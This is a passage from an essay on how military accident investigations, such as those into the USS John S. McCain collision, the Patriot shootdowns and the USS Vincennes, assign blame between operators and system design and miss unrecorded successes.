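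A better example may be the collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker in 2017, which killed ten sailors. In backup mode, the ship's touch-screen controls let crew at different stations take over steering, and the sailors lost track of who controlled what. The NTSB found that the design had made their errors more likely. According to *Machine Failing*, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while the organisations responsible for the software were not held accountable. The officers bore some of the blame, since the commander had chosen the backup mode himself.

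Investigators generally attribute accidents to a wider range of causes than Elish's image suggests. The British inquiry listed eight kinds of contributory factor, and the BEA covered training and cockpit design as well as the pilots' actions. Blame falls on fewer people later, when a court or a commander has to decide whom to punish. It is much easier to prove that one person was looking at a phone than that a particular manager's staffing decision caused a death.

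### What accident reports leave out

Once investigators know an aircraft was friendly, each clue looks more obvious than it did at the time. The Army board decided there had been enough evidence to stop the missile heading for the F/A-18. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and he is probably right, since the tactical director had seconds to pick out clues that the board could study for months.

Hawley's own account has the same weakness. He describes the shootdowns as "incidents waiting to happen", which is easy to say afterwards. He has better evidence than most people who say it, because he warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. But he admits that specialists in his field are good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make and very weak at predicting when or how many. Such a warning can be correct without helping the Army decide how much to spend on prevention.

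Investigators can also choose where to stop looking. *Machine Failing* argues that military boards tend to avoid examining a system's design because the officers who sit on them do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. It gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The 153-page official report refers to the captain over 70 times but does not mention RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system. An RCA engineer had earlier argued, without success, for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing.

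Even a thorough investigation may lack data. The Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot incidents, which may be one reason the accounts disagree about something as basic as whether someone ordered a launch.

The most serious gap in accident investigations is that they leave out the supervisors who got it right. If a Patriot crew waited a few seconds and the "missile" turned out to be an aircraft, nobody convened a board of inquiry. Suppose that crews faced 20 false alarms during the war and held fire on 18 of them, catching 90% of the system's mistakes. If they had instead faced only two false alarms and fired both times, they would have caught none. The wreckage, witness statements and official findings about the two lost aircraft could be identical in both cases, so the Army cannot tell from the number of shootdowns how good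 its crews were at preventing them.
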